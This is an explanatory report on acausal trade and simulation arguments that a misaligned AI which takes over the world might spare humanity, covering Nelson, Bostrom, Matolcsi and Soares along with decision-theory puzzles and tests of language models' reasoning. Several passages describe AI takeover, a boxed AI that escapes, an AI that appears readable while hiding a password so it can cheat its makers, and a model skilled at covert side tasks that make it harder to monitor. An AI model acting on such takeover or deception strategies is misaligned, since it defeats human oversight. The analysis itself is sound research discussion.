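# Acausal trade and reciprocity arguments that a misaligned AI would spare humanity

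## The proposed bargain and the ideas behind it

Some writers on AI risk argue that an AI could seize the world against human wishes and still leave humans alive, for reasons other than kindness. In their account, other civilizations, out of reach of ours, built AIs and stayed in control of them. Some of those civilizations would give up resources to save people on worlds that lost control, and could work out how the AI on such a world behaves. An AI that spared its makers would then get something it values, in a place it can never visit, in exchange for leaving them one planet. The two sides never communicate. Dávid Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) turned the idea into a concrete offer of ten planets for one.

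### Why an AI would need a reason to spare Earth

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers wanted. In this debate, the term also implies that the AI has taken control of its world. The standard example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It bears humans no ill will, but leaving them alive would mean giving up other uses for their planet, their sunlight and the matter in their bodies. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a list of propositions that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) answered one by one.

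Sparing Earth would mean giving up only a tiny fraction of what the AI could take. The reachable universe, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could get to before cosmic expansion carries the rest away, contains billions of galaxies. Still, an AI that gains nothing by sparing Earth has no reason to accept even a tiny loss, and the bargain is meant to give it a reason. A separate argument holds that an AI might care about humans a little for their own sake, but the bargain's defenders mean it to work on an AI that is wholly indifferent to them.

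### Where the other civilizations are

"Elsewhere" can mean several things, and writers sometimes switch between them. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, the world keeps splitting into different histories, called branches, and everything physics allows happens in some branch. If quantum chance could have changed how AI turned out, then in some branches humans built an AI that did what they wanted. The other civilizations may instead be in this universe but too far away for light ever to connect them with Earth, since space may extend well past what telescopes can see, perhaps forever. The broadest meaning comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who proposed that every mathematically possible universe exists, including those with different laws of physics.

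Adding up gains and losses over all these places requires giving each branch or universe a weight, called its measure. In quantum physics, a branch's measure is its squared amplitude, which works like the probability of that history. There is no agreed rule for an infinite space or for all mathematical universes. Matolcsi concedes that simply counting copies may not be valid in an infinite universe and leaves the problem for the future.

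In this report, a doomed branch is one in which a misaligned AI has taken over. A payer is a civilization that kept control of its own future and offers resources to misaligned AIs elsewhere if they spare their makers. Payers might be other versions of humanity or aliens.

### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate or affect each other. Each acts on a prediction of what the other does. Two old puzzles from decision theory show why some people take the idea seriously.

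In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time sets out two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000. The closed one holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take the closed box alone, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the player chooses, so whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone. Yet players who take only the closed box average $990,000, while players who take both average $11,000.

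The other puzzle is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Two duplicates of a person sit in separate, identical rooms. Each can either take $1 or have the bank send $10 to the other. Taking the dollar leaves a player $1 better off whatever the other does. But the duplicates reason identically, so either both take the dollar and leave with $1 each, or both send the $10 and leave with $10 each.

Causal decision theory is the view that an agent should consider only what its act causes. The closed box is already full or empty, and the agent cannot affect its copy's choice, so a causal reasoner takes both boxes and keeps the dollar.

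Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should consider what its act is evidence for, including how similar agents act. An evidential reasoner takes one box because doing so is excellent evidence that the million is there, and sends the $10 because doing so is excellent evidence that the copy is sending too.

Logical decision theory is a family of views on which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. The predictor worked through the player's procedure before filling the boxes, and the copy is running the same procedure. In these two puzzles, logical decision theory gives the same advice as the evidential view, but the two give different advice in other cases.

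Another term that matters for the bargain is *updateless agent*, which means an agent that follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it is in. Suppose Alice draws a card, equally likely to be a king or an ace, and may show it to Bob or hide it. Bob then states, as accurately as he can, the probability *p* that the card is an ace, and Alice receives 100 × (1 − *p*²) points. If Alice draws a king, she is tempted to show it, because Bob will say 0 and she will get 100 points. But if she shows every king, Bob will infer that every hidden card is an ace and say 1, so she will get 0 points for aces and average 50 overall. If she always hides the card, Bob's best estimate is ½, and she gets 75 points every time. An updateless Alice therefore hides the king, giving up 25 points when she draws a king in order to gain 75 when she draws an ace.

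Humans who kept control of their world and gave up resources on behalf of humans who lost theirs would be doing much the same thing. One commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that the argument does not need the other worlds to exist, because a roughly updateless agent with reasonable starting beliefs would give weight to merely possible worlds.

The parties to the bargain are far from being copies of each other, though, since the AI wants paperclips and the party rewarding it wants living people. Prediction in both directions might still make a deal possible. The rewarder would base the reward on what the AI would do, and the AI would base its conduct on what the rewarder would reward. One of the main points in dispute is whether prediction is enough to support a bargain between such different minds.

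### One planet for ten

A toy case shows how both sides could gain. Suppose there are only two branches, of equal measure, one where the AI won and one where humans won, and each winner controls *N* planets. The AI leaves Earth to the humans in its branch. In the other branch, humans fill ten planets with paperclips for the AI, only because they predict that it spares Earth.

| | Humans' branch: planets for humans | Humans' branch: planets for paperclips | AI's branch: planets for paperclips | AI's branch: planets for humans |
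|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bargain | *N* | 0 | *N* | 0 |
| Bargain | *N* − 10 | 10 | *N* − 1 | 1 |

For an AI with linear returns, each further planet is worth as much as the last. Without the bargain, such an AI averages ½*N* planets of paperclips over the two branches. With the bargain, it averages ½(*N* − 1) + ½ × 10, which is ½*N* + 4.5. It never sees the extra planets, but it still gains if it values paperclips wherever they are.

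The humans' average falls from ½*N* planets to ½*N* − 4.5, so they lose exactly what the AI gains. If they also had linear returns, the deal would be bad for them, and changing the number of planets they offer wouldn't help. With equal measures, any offer large enough for the AI to accept would give away more planets than the humans get back.

The bargain works because most people value each further planet less than the one before. Suppose *n* planets in a branch are worth ln(1 + *n*) to humans, and *N* is a trillion. In the branch where humans lost, going from no planets to one gains them about 0.69. In the branch where they won, giving up ten of their trillion planets loses them about 0.00000000001. The gain is roughly seventy billion times the loss. The exact curve hardly matters, so long as the first planet, where everybody lives, is worth far more than the last ten.

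Matolcsi acknowledges that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of good lives and sees twice the planets as twice the value. His own motive is the ordinary wish that an AI not kill his friends and their children, and he would give up planets that could have held flourishing people to satisfy it. He also points out that the deal would not prevent most of the loss, because in the branch where the AI takes over, humans keep Earth and the AI keeps everything else.

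The assumption that humans and the AI win in branches of equal measure is a simplification. If humans won in a smaller share of branches, they would have to offer more planets to give the AI the same incentive. The rescuers also need not be human. In an insurance pool, civilizations that do not yet know their fate all promise to rescue the losers if they win, so competent aliens might save humanity if it lost. After reading the comments on his post, Matolcsi said he would now emphasize this framing more.

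### What has to be true

The toy case takes a great deal for granted. Outside it, the bargain needs all of the following:

1. Payers can predict whether a given AI would spare its makers, and the AI can predict that they will reward it for doing so.
2. The AI gives weight to benefits that its conduct does not cause, or else suspects that it is inside a payer's simulation.
3. Civilizations that kept control still pay once they know that they are safe.
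4. Payers, whether humans in nearby branches or aliens further off, have enough measure between them to make an offer worth noticing.
5. The AI cares about what happens in places it will never reach, and payers can find out what it would like done there.
6. The payment is worth more to the AI than what it loses by sparing humans, including any delay to its expansion, and payers can afford it.
7. Nobody else offers the AI more for doing something different with Earth or with the people on it.
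8. What the AI delivers in return is something that humans would recognise as survival.

### From deterrence to payment

The idea began as a threat in 2007, when Rolf Nelson wrote to SL4, an online mailing list, to ask what a person living then could do to deter a rogue AI in 2040. Nelson imagined two futures. In one, a friendly AI arrives and all is well. In the other, an AI whose only goal is to work out some calculation to 400 decimal places is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, killing everyone as a side effect.

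Nelson proposed making a widely publicized promise. If the good future came about, Nelson would ask the friendly AI to build a copy of the rogue one, with the same goals and observations as the original, and run it up to the moment of decision. Nelson would shut the copy down before it finished its calculation if it moved to destroy mankind, and let it finish if it relented. The real rogue AI, having absorbed the internet, would know about the promise and could not be sure whether it was the original in 2040 or the copy some years later. In a second version, Nelson would ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best, and then keep that promise as though someone had made it in 2007.

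Philosophers had already considered similar ideas. In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on the blog where Nelson developed the plan, Nelson cited a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga. In the paper, a villain named Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil ought to surrender because he can't tell whether he is the original or the duplicate, but said he was "not entirely comfortable" with that conclusion.

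A draft on the same blog gives a numerical example of the AI's choice. Alice and Bob each offer to build a friendly AI. One would succeed and the other would build a ruthless reward-maximizer by mistake, but nobody can tell in advance which. In Nelson's solution, they first promise that if they get a friendly AI, it will build the reward-maximizer the other person would have built, show it the same observations, and switch it off unless it leaves people a reasonable freedom. They then toss a coin to decide who builds. Taking over with no regard for anyone earns the reward-maximizer 1 if its world is real and 0 if its world is a simulation. Taking over while sparing people earns it 0.999 either way. If it assigns probability *p* to being in the simulation, its expected reward from ruthlessness is 1 − *p*, so it does better by sparing people whenever *p* exceeds 0.001.

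Nelson wrote on the blog that the idea had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing given the stakes, and listed ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or its makers might have built in an axiom that its world is real. A revised list, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), covered problems with the people who would run the simulations. They might not bother once the danger had passed, the simulations might require too many resources, or there might never have been any real chance of a friendly outcome. All of these worries came back in the later debate about who would keep humanity's side of the bargain.

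Others on the mailing list soon reworked the threat into something closer to cooperation, with friendly and rogue AIs simulating one another and each making some concessions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then briefly discussed the simulation idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". He reasoned that a mature civilization could use few resources to simulate great numbers of young AIs still confined to part of one planet, so such an AI should take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation. An AI with a modest aim, such as the existence of forty-five virtual paperclips, could get all it wants from a simulator and might behave accordingly. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would probably act as if its world were real, because only in a real world could it make very many. *Message to Any Future AI*, a later essay addressed to the machine itself,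 cites Nelson's plan as one reason for a young AI to think that someone is testing its benevolence.

Matolcsi's version addresses the greedy AI by changing the reward. Nelson's rogue AI could hope only to complete its calculation, but Matolcsi's simulated AI receives ten planets in the real universe outside the simulation if it behaves. That makes giving up one planet worthwhile even for an AI that wants as many paperclips as it can get. An AI that misbehaves would not be tortured and probably would not be deleted, but would only get a server to run on. To behave well, the AI must stop any rival AI, do the humans no other harm, and rewrite its own code so that it will leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this early, before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is a simulation. It can then conquer the rest of the universe while still bound by its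 promise. Matolcsi was replying to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued in 2022 that decision theory would not rescue humanity, but his stated main reason for publishing was to leave evidence for a future AI to read, as Nelson had also counted on one doing.

Matolcsi's simulation scheme and acausal trade appeal to different motives in the AI and fail in different ways, though he treats them as basically one proposal. In the simulation variant, the AI spares humans because it cannot tell whether it has really taken over a world or is being tested in a simulation. The simulators need many convincing simulations, since the AI's suspicion should grow with their number. This scheme can influence even an AI that follows causal decision theory, because good conduct inside a simulation causes the reward. In the trade variant, the AI may be quite sure that its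 world is real and that nobody is watching. It gives up the planet because trading partners elsewhere reward the AIs that they predict will do so. The number of simulations then doesn't matter, as several commenters on Matolcsi's post objected, and a partner who could predict the AI by analysis alone would need none. However, the trade variant requires an AI that cares about distant places and does not reason purely causally. Matolcsi grants that a perfectly consistent AI would see no difference between a million simulations that each offer ten planets and a single accurate prediction that offers ten million. He would still run the million simulations, in case the first AI to take over is less consistent.

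## How one side's payment could depend on the other's conduct

A payment helps humans only if it depends on how the AI treats them. Nate Soares based his 2022 case against the bargain on this point. He kept meeting people who had heard that agents using logical decision theory take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with their copies. They concluded that such agents are friendly to one another, so even a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars. In Soares's view, a paperclip maximizer using this theory cooperates only when doing so gets it more paperclips, which requires the other side's action to depend on its own.

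### Boxes and rocks

Soares begins with a being named Omicron, who puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another and lets a player take either or both. A logical decision theorist takes both, because Omicron filled the boxes without regard to what the player would do, so leaving the $1,000 behind would gain the player nothing.

In Newcomb's problem, whether the closed box contains $1,000,000 depends on the player, and the dependence can be very weak. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, a player who takes only the closed box gets $1,000,000 × *q* on average, while a player who takes both gets $1,000,000 × (1 − *q*) + $1,000. Taking one box has the higher average payoff when 2*q* − 1 is more than 0.001, so the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time.

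Taking one box raises the chance that the million is there by 2*q* − 1, called *d* here, for dependence. Giving something up is worthwhile when *d* times the value of the prize is more than the value of what is given up. In the toy bargain of one planet for ten, with branches of equal measure and an AI with linear returns, *d* has to be more than one tenth. With Omicron, *d* is zero, so no prize would be large enough to justify giving anything up.

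Soares's other case is a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. If the rock replaces one of the duplicates in the earlier game, it always sends the $10. The other player gets $10 by also sending and $11 by taking the dollar, so a logical decision theorist takes the dollar.

Soares allows an exception. Suppose only 10% of opponents are rocks, and the other 90% send money only to players who would send money both to them and to rocks. A player who sends to everybody gets $10 every time. A player who exploits rocks gets $11 from them but only $1 in the other games, for an average of $2. Someone hoping for mercy could imagine that the universe is like this, full of powerful agents who punish anyone who exploits the helpless. Soares doubts it, and adds that the outcome depends on how much such agents would pay, not on how many there are.

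### Launching an AI that nobody can read

Humans who build a misaligned AI by accident are in the rock's position. Soares imagines a paperclip maximizer in a locked box that promises humans half the universe if they release it. He expects that a real one would break out, but assumes for the sake of argument that the lock holds. The humans inspect the code, don't fully understand it, and estimate a 50% chance that the AI will keep its word. They release it because the expected quarter of the universe is more than they expect to get from the next AI.

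Their mistake is that they would have made the same estimate about a traitor. The share of the universe that ends up as paperclips shows what the AI has to gain by honesty:

| | Humans cannot tell the two apart | Humans can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| AI that keeps the bargain | ½ | ½ |
| AI that breaks the bargain | 1 | 0 |

Only where humans can tell the two apart does honesty produce more paperclips.

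Humans would have a stronger case if they asked for less. A star system is roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe, so the AI should hand one over if there is even that small a chance that its release depended on doing so. But Soares guesses that a superintelligence could establish that the chance is even lower. That fraction is about the chance of eighty fair coins all landing heads, and an AI that can scan its makers' brains might gather that much evidence that they were checking the wrong things. His argument is weaker here than for half the universe, because it requires the AI to be almost perfectly certain about the people who released it.

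The boxed AI has some reason to make itself readable, since that would get it released, but it has a stronger reason to look readable while planning to cheat. Soares describes an AI that hides a password, "potato", in a part of its mind that humans can't understand. Alien superintelligences can find the password and see that the AI cooperates with anyone able to find it. Humans can't find it, so the AI keeps its alien trading partners and cheats the humans.

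*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes simple programs that can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by reading each other's source code. One of them, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against a copy that differs only in formatting. FairBot looks for a proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of P, each program would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. A FairBot never cooperates with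 an opponent that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only true things about the two programs.

Today's AI systems are nothing like FairBot, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of intentions. They could also become harder to monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at finishing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

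Soares also argues that people who could verify such a bargain wouldn't need it. To verify it, they would have to find the promise in the AI's mind, make sure that no hidden part would later overwrite it, and confirm that it was a promise to do something they actually wanted. He thinks people with that much insight could probably build an aligned AI. They could also do without the bargain by keeping the paperclip maximizer frozen on a disk unless it wrote a new AI that they could verify, one that would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on human ends. Checking a mind for one disposition may turn out to be easier than building a mind to specification, and Soares admits that he isn't certain. But his conclusion about people who launch an AI without checking its mind doesn't depend on this stronger claim.

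### A partner that can read the AI

Defenders of the bargain answer that the payer is a civilization that succeeded in aligning its superintelligence and has plenty of time to study minds. It can work out what kinds of AI might have taken over on Earth and how each would treat its makers, and pay only the ones that spare them. The humans in the doomed branch are the subject of the trade but don't carry it out, so their ignorance doesn't matter. Matolcsi likewise argues that although nobody alive today could fool a superintelligence with a simulation, a civilization spanning galaxies might be able to.

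I take it that this answers the dependence argument as far as the payer's side is concerned.

The AI's side is harder, because the AI must also predict the payer.

A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* pointed out that an AI gives up the most by sparing humans during the takeover and just after it, when its ability to predict may still be limited. If the AI can't yet tell real payers from imaginary ones, its conduct doesn't depend on whether anyone will actually pay. A payer then gains nothing by paying, so it keeps its planets. The trade doesn't happen, because the AI can guess that it won't be paid.

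The commenter thought that a well-specified binding commitment might avoid this problem. If payers have bound themselves to reward every AI that spares its makers, a young AI only has to guess the general rule, which is far easier than modelling a superintelligence. But a promise by the humans in the doomed branch wouldn't be enough, because payers in other branches or on alien worlds would need to have made similar promises.

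Another suggestion in the same discussion was that the AI could keep humans alive until it was clever enough to study possible payers, then kill the humans if it expected no payment. It would still have to keep people alive through the takeover and its own rapid growth, which participants thought was most of the burden of sparing them. Matolcsi's simulation scheme rules out waiting anyway, because the AI has to commit itself early.

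### Why the number of simulations drops out

Suppose a payer has measure *m* relative to the doomed branch and splits *R* planets evenly among *N* simulated AIs that behave well. Consider an AI that wants paperclips in any branch. If its policy is to spare humans, it loses one planet in the doomed branch and gains *R* planets in the payer's branch, which are worth *mR* when weighted by measure. It should therefore spare them if *mR* is more than 1. This result doesn't depend on *N*, which could even be zero.

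A causal decision theorist with the same goal considers whether it is in a simulation. The odds that it is are *mN* to 1. If it is, good conduct causes a payment of *R*/*N* planets, and if it isn't, good conduct means giving up one planet. Since *mN* × *R*/*N* is again *mR*, the number of simulations cancels here too. But here the payer must run at least one simulation, because with none, this AI is sure that its world is real and that nothing it does can cause a payment.

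The number of simulations, *N*, matters more to an AI that cares about its own experiences or survival, because a payer can't make up for a small chance of survival by offering more of it. Such an AI considers the probability that it is in a simulation, which rises with *N*. An AI that rounds small probabilities down to zero, as people often do, would also respond to *N*.

Soares used similar arithmetic against a version in which the AI gives humans half the universe, and they use it to run copies of the AI and pay those copies 1% of the universe for good conduct. However many copies they run, the AI gets 51% of the universe by cooperating and all of it by refusing. Matolcsi agrees that this version fails. In his own proposal, humans ask for much less than they offer, and the payment comes from a branch that the AI doesn't control.

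### Offers and threats

Soares also considers a harsher scheme, in which surviving humans run many copies of the AI and give them low rewards unless it submits. He classes this as a threat, because the humans would use their own resources to make the AI worse off in the hope of changing its conduct. He expects logical decision theorists to ignore threats, since an agent that gives in will attract more of them. The scheme could influence such an agent only if humans would carry out the punishment even while knowing that it had no effect, and people who defend the plan because it might work are not that committed.

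An agent can discourage threats without refusing every one. Suppose a bully gets 5 points if the victim yields, loses 100 if neither backs down, and would get 2 from a fair settlement. If the victim yields 97% of the time, the bully averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85 points, less than the 2 it would get by settling.

An offer leaves the AI no worse off if it refuses, and an AI known to accept good offers benefits by attracting more of them. Matolcsi says that his scheme makes only offers, since an AI that fails the test can still retire to a server. He opposes threats mainly on moral grounds. Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what the AI wants. An AI that cares about the average reward of all its copies is worse off if someone creates copies and gives them little, but a paperclip maximizer loses no paperclips when a simulated version of it gets none. Matolcsi thinks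 that most goals would make an AI glad that the simulated versions existed.

### Correlation in place of prediction

In 2017, the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld developed a way for agents to cooperate without predicting each other in detail. It is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a big enough universe, many agents reason alike but want different things. If one of them spends some resources on what the others want, that is evidence that the others are doing the same. Each needs only a rough idea of what the others value.

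Even a slight correlation with each agent can make giving worthwhile if there are many agents. Suppose that when an agent gives up $1, each of a thousand others becomes one percentage point more likely to send it $1. The giver then expects $10 back, a net gain of $9. Johannes Treutlein later modelled the idea as a bargaining problem in which agents are unsure of one another's values. He showed that the cooperators must all maximize the same weighted sum of their goals to reach an outcome that none can improve on without making another worse off. In his examples, the gains shrink as an agent becomes less confident that the others exist.

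For a misaligned AI, sparing humans would be evidence that superintelligences elsewhere are making concessions to goals like its own. But this AI already knows it has taken over, so it may reason that its choice is evidence only about other AIs that have done the same, and those have little to offer it. This again raises the question of updatelessness, which is whether an agent should set aside what it knows about its own position.

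Evidential reasoning also gives the AI no reason to spare the humans who launched it blind. An evidential reasoner still takes both of Omicron's boxes and the dollar from the rock, because its choice is no evidence about what Omicron or the rock did. Correlation gives the AI a reason to cooperate only with partners who reason somewhat as it does and whose choices it has not yet observed.

Logical decision theory requires more than correlation, and critics doubt that it can specify what else is needed. An essay titled *Functional Decision Theory*, after the best-known theory in the logical family, gives the example of two predictors in Newcomb's problem who always make the same predictions. One runs a simulation of the player, and the other checks for a gene correlated with taking both boxes. The theory recommends taking one box when the predictor uses the simulation and both when it uses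 the gene, although the boxes would contain the same money in either case. The essay also argues that unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the player, there is no fact about what its calculation would have produced if the player's had produced a different result.

If that is right, it is unclear whether a payer's decision ever depends on the AI's in the way Soares requires, since a payer would rarely run an exact copy. His argument about the humans in the doomed branch still holds, because it can also be made in terms of evidence. The essay's author leans towards causal decision theory, under which trade without simulations fails altogether.

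### How language models reason about such problems

Which of these theories a future AI would follow is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun testing language models on it. The main test is DTBench, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 multiple-choice questions with correct answers, on which guessing scores 40%, and another 130 about the model's own attitudes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reproduces some of the questions, including one about whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before facing a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. One of the attitude questions is about a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, in which one chooses first but the other doesn't see the choice.

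The best models understand the theories very well. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 was right on 98% of the questions that have a correct answer.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also reports that the better a recent Anthropic model understood decision theory, the more often it favored the evidential view over the causal one. Both understanding and agreement with the evidential view rose when a model did more computing before it answered. The company also examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that the theory gave the same answer as the evidential view, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the theory gave the same answer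 as the causal view, and it chose that answer in 10.

There were only 12 of those cases, and no expert had labelled what functional decision theory recommends in them. Anthropic also noted that knowing it was being tested may have influenced the model. Still, the results suggest that the model is closer to Soares's agent than to an evidential reasoner, and such an agent would not give up a planet because of correlation alone. Similarly, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory as the correct theory 100 times out of 100.

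A model may not act on the views it endorses. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, which reports tests from 2025, warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. In its pilot results, models cooperated with a twin less readily than they took one box, though the two problems have much the same structure. Some attitude questions also measure things other than decision theory. One, discussed in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, asks whether an assistant must warn a programmer that her training method will produce an agent that leans towards causal decision theory. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as a causal answer but may reflect the model's view of an assistant's duties.

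Training can also change these attitudes. The Kimi experiment trained Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. Two cooperators got 1 point each, and two defectors got nothing. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each against the other 15, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If half the group cooperated, a cooperator averaged −1/15 of a point and a defector 16/15, so training favoured defection even though the copies would all score higher if they all cooperated than if they all defected.

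After 70 rounds, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate with a twin, Kimi answered yes in 0 of 20 tries before training and 18 of 20 afterwards.

The researchers chose a simple set-up in which the effect would be easy to find, and they had no good estimate of how large it is when commercial models are trained. They also thought developers might easily override it by training models to have the attitudes they want. A comment on Redwood Research's blog adds that the effect depends on the copies choosing independently during training. If the trainers fixed the randomness so that both copies always made the same choice, cooperators would score better and training would no longer favour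 causal reasoning.

All these tests use either copies or predictors whose accuracy is given in the question. A misaligned AI weighing the bargain would have to judge for itself whether a payer with quite different goals exists and can predict what the AI will do. A model's score on DTBench is a poor guide to how it would judge that.

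## Why a winner would still pay after learning that it won

Even if each side could predict the other perfectly, each would have to carry out its side of the trade after it had already won. The AI would leave Earth alone after taking over, and humans would fill ten planets with paperclips after building an AI that does what they want. By then, the AI would know that it is not in the branch where humans hand out planets, and the humans would know that no AI is about to kill them, so doing so would look like a pure loss to either winner.

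Each side can benefit from the bargain only if it is the kind of agent that would still honor it after winning. If an AI predicted that humans who won would keep their ten planets, it would gain nothing by sparing Earth. Humans would likewise get nothing for their ten planets if they predicted that the AI would take Earth anyway.

### A coin that has already landed

Counterfactual mugging is a puzzle with the same structure. A predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have handed over the $100 on tails. The player knows these rules.

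| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Policy of refusing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, it is clearly better to be someone who pays. Once the coin has landed tails, handing over $100 seems to gain the agent nothing, because the $10,000 was only on offer for heads. An agent that updates does whatever looks best given everything it now knows, so it refuses. An updateless agent pays because that policy has the better average payoff, which is also why Alice hides her king in the card game.

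As in Newcomb's problem, the predictor doesn't have to be perfect. With these sums, paying is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

In the bargain, the question of who won replaces the coin toss. For the AI, winning corresponds to tails, when it has to give up a planet, and a human victory corresponds to heads, when it receives ten. For humans, their own victory is tails and the AI's is heads. Each side also acts as the other's predictor.

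In the toy case of one planet for ten, a policy of giving up a planet if it wins gains the AI 4.5 planets on average before it knows the outcome. Once the AI knows that it has won, following the policy only loses it one planet. Humans who know they are safe likewise see only the ten planets they are giving away.

### Caring about other branches

If quantum chance decided who won, both outcomes exist in separate branches under the many-worlds interpretation, and an agent can care about both. With an ordinary coin, there may be no world in which it landed the other way.

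An AI that values paperclips in every branch doesn't need to be updateless to spare Earth. When it discovers that it has taken over, it learns which branch it is in, but the other branch still exists. Sparing Earth means one planet fewer in its own branch and ten more in the other, so the AI does so if it gives weight to a reward that it doesn't cause.

An AI that values only its own branch gains nothing from ten planets in another branch. It pays only if it is updateless, meaning that it follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which branch was its own. At that point, its branch might have been the one where humans pay.

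Such an AI may never have been uncertain, though. If it existed only in the doomed branch and first considered the bargain after taking over, it would have to choose as if it didn't know who would win, though it had never been in that position. This is easier for an AI that considered the bargain while humans could still have stopped it, because it didn't yet know who would win and could have settled its policy then.

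Humans differ in the same way. Those who care about people in other branches think ten planets is a small sacrifice to save them, while those who care only about their own friends, who are already safe, consider the planets wasted.

### Whether a promise binds a later self

Matolcsi worried that humans might not keep their side of the deal. At the time, he feared that an AI would kill everyone he knew and loved, so giving up ten planets seemed trivial. After a million years of safety he might feel differently, and might have become a total utilitarian who thinks that giving up ten planets for one is a bad trade. He therefore wanted to commit himself in advance, and expected to keep his word.

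Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, advised against promising to carry out the scheme. He thought people should promise only to think carefully about it once the danger has passed, since acausal trade could be frightening and strong commitments might be a mistake. Matolcsi agreed that the risk of blackmail ruled out a blanket promise. But he feared that his later self, with nothing at stake, would "think carefully" and decide that he was a total utilitarian after all. He suggested promising to go ahead if no serious new drawbacks appeared and the pros and cons still looked roughly as they did in 2024.

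Wei Dai, who first set out updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asked what force such a promise would have. His example was a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that the adult probably would honour a solemn promise to spend one hundred-millionth of the fortune on action figures. The response was that future people may not feel they owe their former selves anything, and that they might miss the hundred-millionth more than people today would. People now get less from each extra dollar partly because they run out of good uses for it, but utilitarians spending directly on what they ultimately value might not run out.

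Another participant thought that a doubtful promise could be enough, because a young AI would be unsure too. If it thought there was a 50% chance that humans would pay, an offer of ten planets would be worth five on average, more than the one planet it would give up. But humans would then have no reason to pay, unless the AI's estimate were connected to whether they actually pay.

Matolcsi's problem is also harder than the coin puzzle because he expects his values to change. An updateless agent ignores the news that it won, but a total utilitarian would turn down the deal even before the toss. Matolcsi's promise would have to bind a future self who disagreed with him about what matters.

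Soares thinks talk of promises misses the point, and illustrates this with the puzzle of Parfit's hitchhiker. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at predicting people will take the traveller to town only if she expects to be paid from a cash machine there. Once in town, the traveller is safe and could leave without paying. Soares would pay because, when he stands at the machine and imagines not paying, he imagines having died in the desert, since the driver would have foreseen his refusal. He thinks an agent needs no commitment if it correctly works out what would have happened had it acted otherwise.

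Soares therefore accepts that some winners would pay. He expects competent civilizations to look for where their own history could have gone wrong, find the AIs able to save people in those branches, and pay them. They would prefer everyone to live and be slightly poorer, and they would not regard any one branch as the real one. He doubts that these civilizations would include anyone much like us, or that they would have much to spend on us in particular.

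One participant in the discussion of Matolcsi's post rejected this attitude, saying that they care only about the real world, find the case for Tegmark's many mathematical universes unconvincing, and see no independent reason to stick to an earlier plan. The reply was that the wish to bind oneself is then puzzling, because if only one world matters, the earlier self would be overruling a later self who knows more about it. The participant answered that the two selves have different incentives. In the desert it is better to be someone the driver expects to pay, but at the cash machine it is better not to pay.

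Wei Dai no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory but still thinks it is better than any other specific theory. If Wei Dai later follows something like it, it will be because it seems right at the time, not because an earlier self committed to it. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests treating cooperation with one's past self separately from decision theory. This approach recommends the same actions, but someone who pays would be doing so to cooperate with an earlier self, and Wei Dai's question about the child applies directly.

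### Binding oneself in advance

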